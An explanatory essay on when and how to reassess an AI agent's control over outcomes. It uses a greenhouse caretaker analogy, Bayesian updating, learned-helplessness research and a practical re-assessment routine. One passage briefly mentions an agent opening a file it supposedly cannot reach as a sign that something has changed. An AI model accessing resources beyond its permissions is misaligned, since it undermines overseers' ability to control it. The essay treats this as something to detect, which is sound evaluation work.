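An assessment of control covers one agent with one set of tools in one environment. The greenhouse's owner may still be relying on her assessment of the caretaker a year later, when all three have changed. She needs to know when to have the caretaker assessed again and how far to trust the old results.

### What makes an assessment out of date

When the assessor measured it, the caretaker's influence over the seedlings' survival was 0.4. Several kinds of change would make that figure wrong or doubtful:

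| Change | Greenhouse example | Influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model or skill | A new caretaker lights the burner only half the time | 0.2 |
| Tool or permission | The owner locks the heater away | 0 |
| Environment | Spring comes, and only one night in ten is frosty | 0.08 |
| Other agents adapting | A rival nursery learns to cut the power whenever it likes | 0 |
| Run of surprising results | Three heated trays die in a row | Unknown |

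The owner knows whether she has locked the heater away, so she can tell the assessor. But a supplier may update an AI model without telling its customers, and the rival nursery won't announce its plans. Surprising results may then be the only sign of a change. These can be successes, such as an agent opening a file it supposedly can't reach.

### A heater that may be broken

On a frosty night, a working heater saves the seedlings 80% of the time, because the power fails on the other 20% of frosty nights. A broken heater never saves them. Suppose the caretaker starts with a probability of 0.05 that the heater is broken, and then a heated tray dies on a frosty night. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

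P(broken | dead tray) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.21

Using odds makes it easier to follow several nights. A dead tray is five times as likely with a broken heater as with a working one, so each dead tray multiplies by five the odds that the heater is broken.

| Frosty nights with a dead tray | Odds that the heater is broken | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5 to 19 | 0.21 |
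| 2 | 25 to 19 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 125 to 19 | 0.87 |

One tray surviving a frosty night would reduce the probability to zero, but a tray surviving a mild night wouldn't change it, because seedlings survive mild nights whether or not the heater works.

The table's figures hold only if power cuts on different nights are independent. If a single storm can cut the power for three nights, three dead trays may be no better evidence than one, in which case the probability should stay at 0.21. The caretaker can check whether an electric clock stopped during the night. If the clock kept running and the tray still died in the frost, the caretaker knows after one night that the heater is broken.

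The table also assumes that nothing else could have killed the seedlings. Suppose a broken heater and a fungus that kills every tray each have a probability of 0.05 and can't both occur. Three dead trays then raise the probability of each cause to about 0.47. The caretaker can be almost sure that something has changed, but can't tell which cause is responsible. The next mild night will show which it is, because only the fungus would kill seedlings then.

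### The trap of not testing

Suppose the fuel for one night costs as much as a fifth of a tray. If the heater works, heating on a frosty night saves 0.8 of a tray on average, so it pays for itself that night only if the probability that the heater works is above 0.25. The caretaker keeps heating after two dead trays, when this probability is 0.43, and stops after three, when it is 0.13.

From then on, the tray dies on every frosty night and survives on every mild one, whether or not the heater works. The caretaker gets no more evidence about the heater, so its probability that the heater is broken stays at 0.87. If the owner repairs the heater and forgets to mention it, the caretaker will keep losing trays all winter without finding out that the heater works.

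People who assign work to AI agents can make the same mistake. A manager who stops giving an agent database work after three failures won't find out that a newer model can do it. The language models that chose among coding contracts had a similar problem because they saw results only for the contracts they accepted.

The caretaker is wrong to consider only tonight's tray. If the caretaker tests the heater once more, the tray survives with probability 0.13 × 0.8, or about 0.11. The test uses fuel worth 0.2 of a tray and saves 0.11 of a tray on average, a net loss of about 0.09. But if the tray survives, the caretaker learns that the heater works and can use it on every later frosty night, gaining 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 each time. With N frosty nights still to come, this adds an average gain of about 0.11 × 0.6 × N, or 0.063N. The test is worthwhile if at least two more frosty nights remain. If twenty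 remain, it gains about 1.2 trays on average.

Better still, the caretaker could run the heater for five minutes and feel whether warm air comes out. This test uses almost no fuel and doesn't put a tray at risk.

### How fast to discount old evidence

The caretaker stays in the trap because it assumes a broken heater stays broken. Suppose instead that, between one frosty night and the next, a working heater breaks with probability 0.002 and someone repairs a broken one with probability 0.038. In the long run, the heater is then broken 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.038) = 5% of the time, which matches the caretaker's starting probability.

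If P is the probability that the heater is broken, its value on the next frosty night, without any new evidence, is

0.962 × P + 0.002 × (1 − P)

The probability that the heater does not work falls from 0.87 to 0.84, 0.80, 0.77 and then 0.74. By the fourth frosty night, the chance that it works is above 0.25, so heating is worthwhile again even for that night's tray alone. A caretaker that allows for repairs will therefore start testing again without being told.

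We can also estimate how often the caretaker should test a broken heater. Suppose it tests every n frosty nights. A repair comes after about 26 frosty nights on average, so the caretaker loses about 0.2 × 26/n on tests before then. After the repair, it waits roughly n/2 frosty nights before its next test and loses 0.6 on each night. The total loss, 5.2/n + 0.3n, is lowest when n is about 4. If repairs were only a quarter as common, the best interval between tests would double to about eight frosty nights.

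A similar choice arises when an assessor keeps a running estimate of a success rate. A common method moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how quickly old results lose their weight, because each new result multiplies the weight of every earlier result by 1 − α. Raab and colleagues use this kind of update to model how people learn whether they have control.

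Suppose the heater breaks for good, and the survival rate on heated nights drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The estimate takes about seven nights to fall halfway to the new rate with α = 0.1, and about 69 with α = 0.01. The faster estimate is also less steady, typically straying by about 0.07 while the true rate stays at 0.9, compared with 0.02 for the slower one. An assessor should accept the less steady estimate if they expect conditions to change every week or two, but not if they expect a change every few years.

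Gradual discounting is the wrong method when the assessor knows when a change happened. Suppose an agent succeeded in 90 of 100 trials before a model update and in 6 of 10 trials after it. Pooling all the trials gives 87%, which is too close to the old figure if the update affected performance. Ignoring the old trials gives 60%, but that relies on only ten results. A reasonable compromise is to count the old record as, say, ten trials with nine successes, which gives 15/20, or 75%. The assessor can choose how many trials to count based on how much earlier updates changed the agent's success rate.

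### Learned helplessness

Psychologists originally explained learned helplessness as a trap of this kind. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall that the research began by accident, when dogs that had received 64 pairings of a tone with a shock later failed to jump a low barrier to escape shocks. To find out why, Seligman and Maier compared three groups of dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a dog in the first but couldn't end them. The third group received no shocks. Only the second group later had trouble learning to escape.

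Seligman and Maier originally proposed that these dogs had learned that ΔP was zero and expected the same in the new box. Maier and Seligman's (1976) review, *Learned Helplessness*, described motivational, cognitive and emotional effects of events that an animal can't control.

Forty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed this account in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. They concluded that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged shock, but that an animal can learn that it has control.

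Much of the evidence comes from rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes the rats passive. When a rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex inhibits those cells. When researchers switched off this region during the shocks, rats with control still turned the wheel as well as the others, but afterwards they were as passive as rats without control. When researchers activated the region in rats without control, those rats later escaped shocks normally. So the rats' later behavior depended on whether this region was active during the shocks, even when its activity didn't match their actual control.

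The new account also explains why the passivity lasts only two or three days. The change in the serotonin cells wears off at about the same time. An animal caught in the caretaker's trap, by contrast, would have no reason to start trying again on the fourth day.

Not everyone accepts the reversal in full. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a commentary on it, objects that the evidence is insufficient to rule out learned helplessness. A more recent review, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still describes animals that learn from repeated failures that effort is useless, even though control may be possible. The rat experiments show that passivity can arise without such learning, but they don't show that the learning never happens in animals or people. A person who has stopped trying can miss a change in the same way as the caretaker.

 

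Earlier experience of control seems to protect animals from becoming passive. Baratta and colleagues describe rats that could end shocks in adolescence and did not become passive after inescapable shocks 56 days later. In the original research, dogs with earlier experience of control kept pressing the panel during inescapable shocks more than dogs that had never been shocked. This persistence wastes effort while nothing works, but it lets an animal discover when an action starts to work.

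Most of these experiments used male rats. Females learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but having control didn't protect them. Their brain activity suggested that they were turning the wheel out of habit. An animal acting out of habit keeps going when its action stops producing the result, while one acting towards a goal slows down. When researchers shifted the females towards goal-directed learning, control protected them too. An assessor therefore can't infer from an agent's skill that it will notice when its actions stop working.

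### Noticing that control has changed

People can track changes in their control when they know that changes are possible. In the experiment with two pilots and three islands, Raab and colleagues switched the pilot eleven times over 360 trials without telling participants when. Participants predicted the next island least accurately just after a switch, then improved. Better working memory partly explained why older participants were more accurate.

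Participants of all ages did better when they had control than when they didn't. Choosing the informative plane also helped them more when they had no control, which suggests that they needed stronger evidence to accept that their choices made no difference. Raab and colleagues think this bias may be useful, because someone who wrongly assumes control at least keeps exploring.

In their simulations, picking the informative plane every time helped only learners that already knew both pilots' rules. Learners without that knowledge did better by choosing at random. Likewise, an assessor who knows what may have changed should pick a test that distinguishes between the possible changes, and one who doesn't should test the agent on a wide variety of tasks.

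People who don't expect a change may miss it. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied judgments about who was controlling a virtual person, not about the participants' own control. Each of 24 participants asked four virtual people the same five questions. Before each interview, an experimenter truthfully said whether a human or a computer would be in control at the start. In two of the interviews, control switched from one to the other without warning after the second question.

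Participants' ratings mostly followed the initial controller. Interviews that began with a human received more human ratings than those that began with a computer, whether or not control changed later. Participants then watched recordings of the interviews, knowing this time that control might have switched, and moved a slider to show who they thought was in control. Their slider ratings didn't shift significantly after either kind of switch. But participants liked a virtual person more when a human controlled the later part of the interview, so the change affected them even though they didn't identify it.

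Participants may have had little to notice, because the "computer" replayed recordings of the same experimenter who provided the live control. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed a small shift. Because the announcement always matched the initial controller, we can't tell whether the announcement or the first impression had more effect.

One participant said they had assumed a single controller throughout. Someone who gives a change zero probability can't discover one, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. When a person and an AI agent hand control back and forth, announcing each handover is safer than expecting others to detect it. An assessor could also have a colleague score the new results without seeing the old assessment.

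### An artificial sense of control

A machine can monitor its own control and change its approach when control seems to fail. *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) proposes a two-layer model of this kind for robots and other artificial agents. The lower layer makes movements and corrects small errors, and the upper layer chooses what to aim for.

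The lower layer compares each movement with the one it intended. It updates its sense of control, s, by the rule

new s = old s + K × (p − old s)

Here p is high when the movement matches the intention, and K sets how much the latest movement counts. The upper layer keeps its own value, which changes more slowly. Every 50 milliseconds, this value rises by 0.1 if the lower layer's value is above it, and falls by 0.1 if the lower layer's value is more than 0.1 below it. When the upper layer's value drops below a threshold, the agent picks a new goal from a list, then waits 300 milliseconds before judging it.

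Suppose the slower value is 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and a gust of wind cuts the lower layer's value to 0.2. After 100 milliseconds the slower value is 0.6, so a short gust doesn't change what the agent does. After 200 milliseconds it is 0.4, and the agent tries something else.

Kahl and colleagues tested the model in 60 simulations of a game in which a spaceship descends past obstacles while drifting sideways. Changing strategy generally raised the agent's sense of control but didn't by itself reduce crashes. A higher threshold led to more strategy changes and a higher sense of control, but not to fewer crashes.

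One possible reason is that the sense of control depends on whether the ship moves as intended. If the ship followed its planned course into an obstacle, the sense of control would stay high until the collision. An agent's sense of control can therefore prompt a new assessment, but the assessment has to measure the outcome that matters.

Once the agent has tried every goal on its list, the tested version of the model starts the list again and could repeat it forever. Kahl and colleagues suggest that a later version could instead reconsider rejected options or explore new ones.

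### A routine for AI agents

The assessor should start with a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the assessment. For an AI caretaker, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Caretaker program, model version and full prompt |
| Outcome and horizon | The seedlings survive one night |
| Tools and permissions | Heater switch and thermometer |
| Measured probabilities | 0.9 with heating and 0.5 without, from 136 nights each |
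| Agent's own estimates | 1.0 with heating and 0.5 without |
| Assumptions | Half of nights are frosty, the power fails on a fifth of those, and nobody else uses the switch |
| Result that triggers a review | Four or more deaths in ten heated nights |

When something changes, the assessor doesn't have to repeat everything:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New model or skill | Success rates, the agent's forecasts and whether it follows instructions |
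| Tool or permission | What the agent can reach, and the outcome with and without the tool |
| Environment | The probability of the outcome both with and without the agent's action |
| Other agents adapting | What the other agents can now do, and the outcome if they do their worst |
| Surprising results | Whether the test still works, and then whichever assumption would best explain the results |

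It also helps to run a small, fixed set of tasks after every change. The best tasks are ones the agent completes about half the time, because its score on them can rise or fall, while a task it always completes can reveal only a loss of ability.

The evidence needed to overturn an assessment depends on what the assessment claimed. A single failure disproves a claim that the agent can ensure an outcome, and a single success disproves a claim that it can't bring one about. A success rate takes more evidence to overturn. Suppose an assessor revises a survival rate of 0.9 after four or more deaths in ten heated nights. If the true rate is still 0.9, that many deaths will happen only about 1.3% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 0.5, they will happen 83% of the time, but if it has fallen only to 0.7, they will happen 35% of the time. Detecting smaller changes reliably therefore requires larger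 batches.

The assessor should choose this rule before seeing the results. Until the new measurements are ready, the safer assumption depends on what the assessment will be used to decide. Someone relying on the agent to save the seedlings should assume its control may have fallen, while someone worried about the harm it could do should assume its control may have grown.

Eventually an agent may complete almost every task in a test suite. If it completes 50 out of 50, its true failure rate on such tasks could still be about 6%, and the score doesn't show how it would do on harder ones. The assessor should report the result as a lower limit on the agent's ability and add harder tasks, as METR did when agents' time horizons became too long for its tests to measure.

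The assessor should also run the old agent on the new tasks. Suppose the old agent completed 48 of the 50 original tasks, and the new agent completes all 50 of those but only 30 of 50 new, harder ones. Comparing 48 with 30 would make the new agent look worse. If the old agent completes only 10 of the harder tasks, the new one is clearly better.

A test suite that an agent has outgrown is most dangerous when someone uses it to argue that the agent can't do something, because a perfect score provides no evidence of a limit. Until harder tests exist, the assessor should rely on restrictions they can inspect, such as which systems the agent's account can access.
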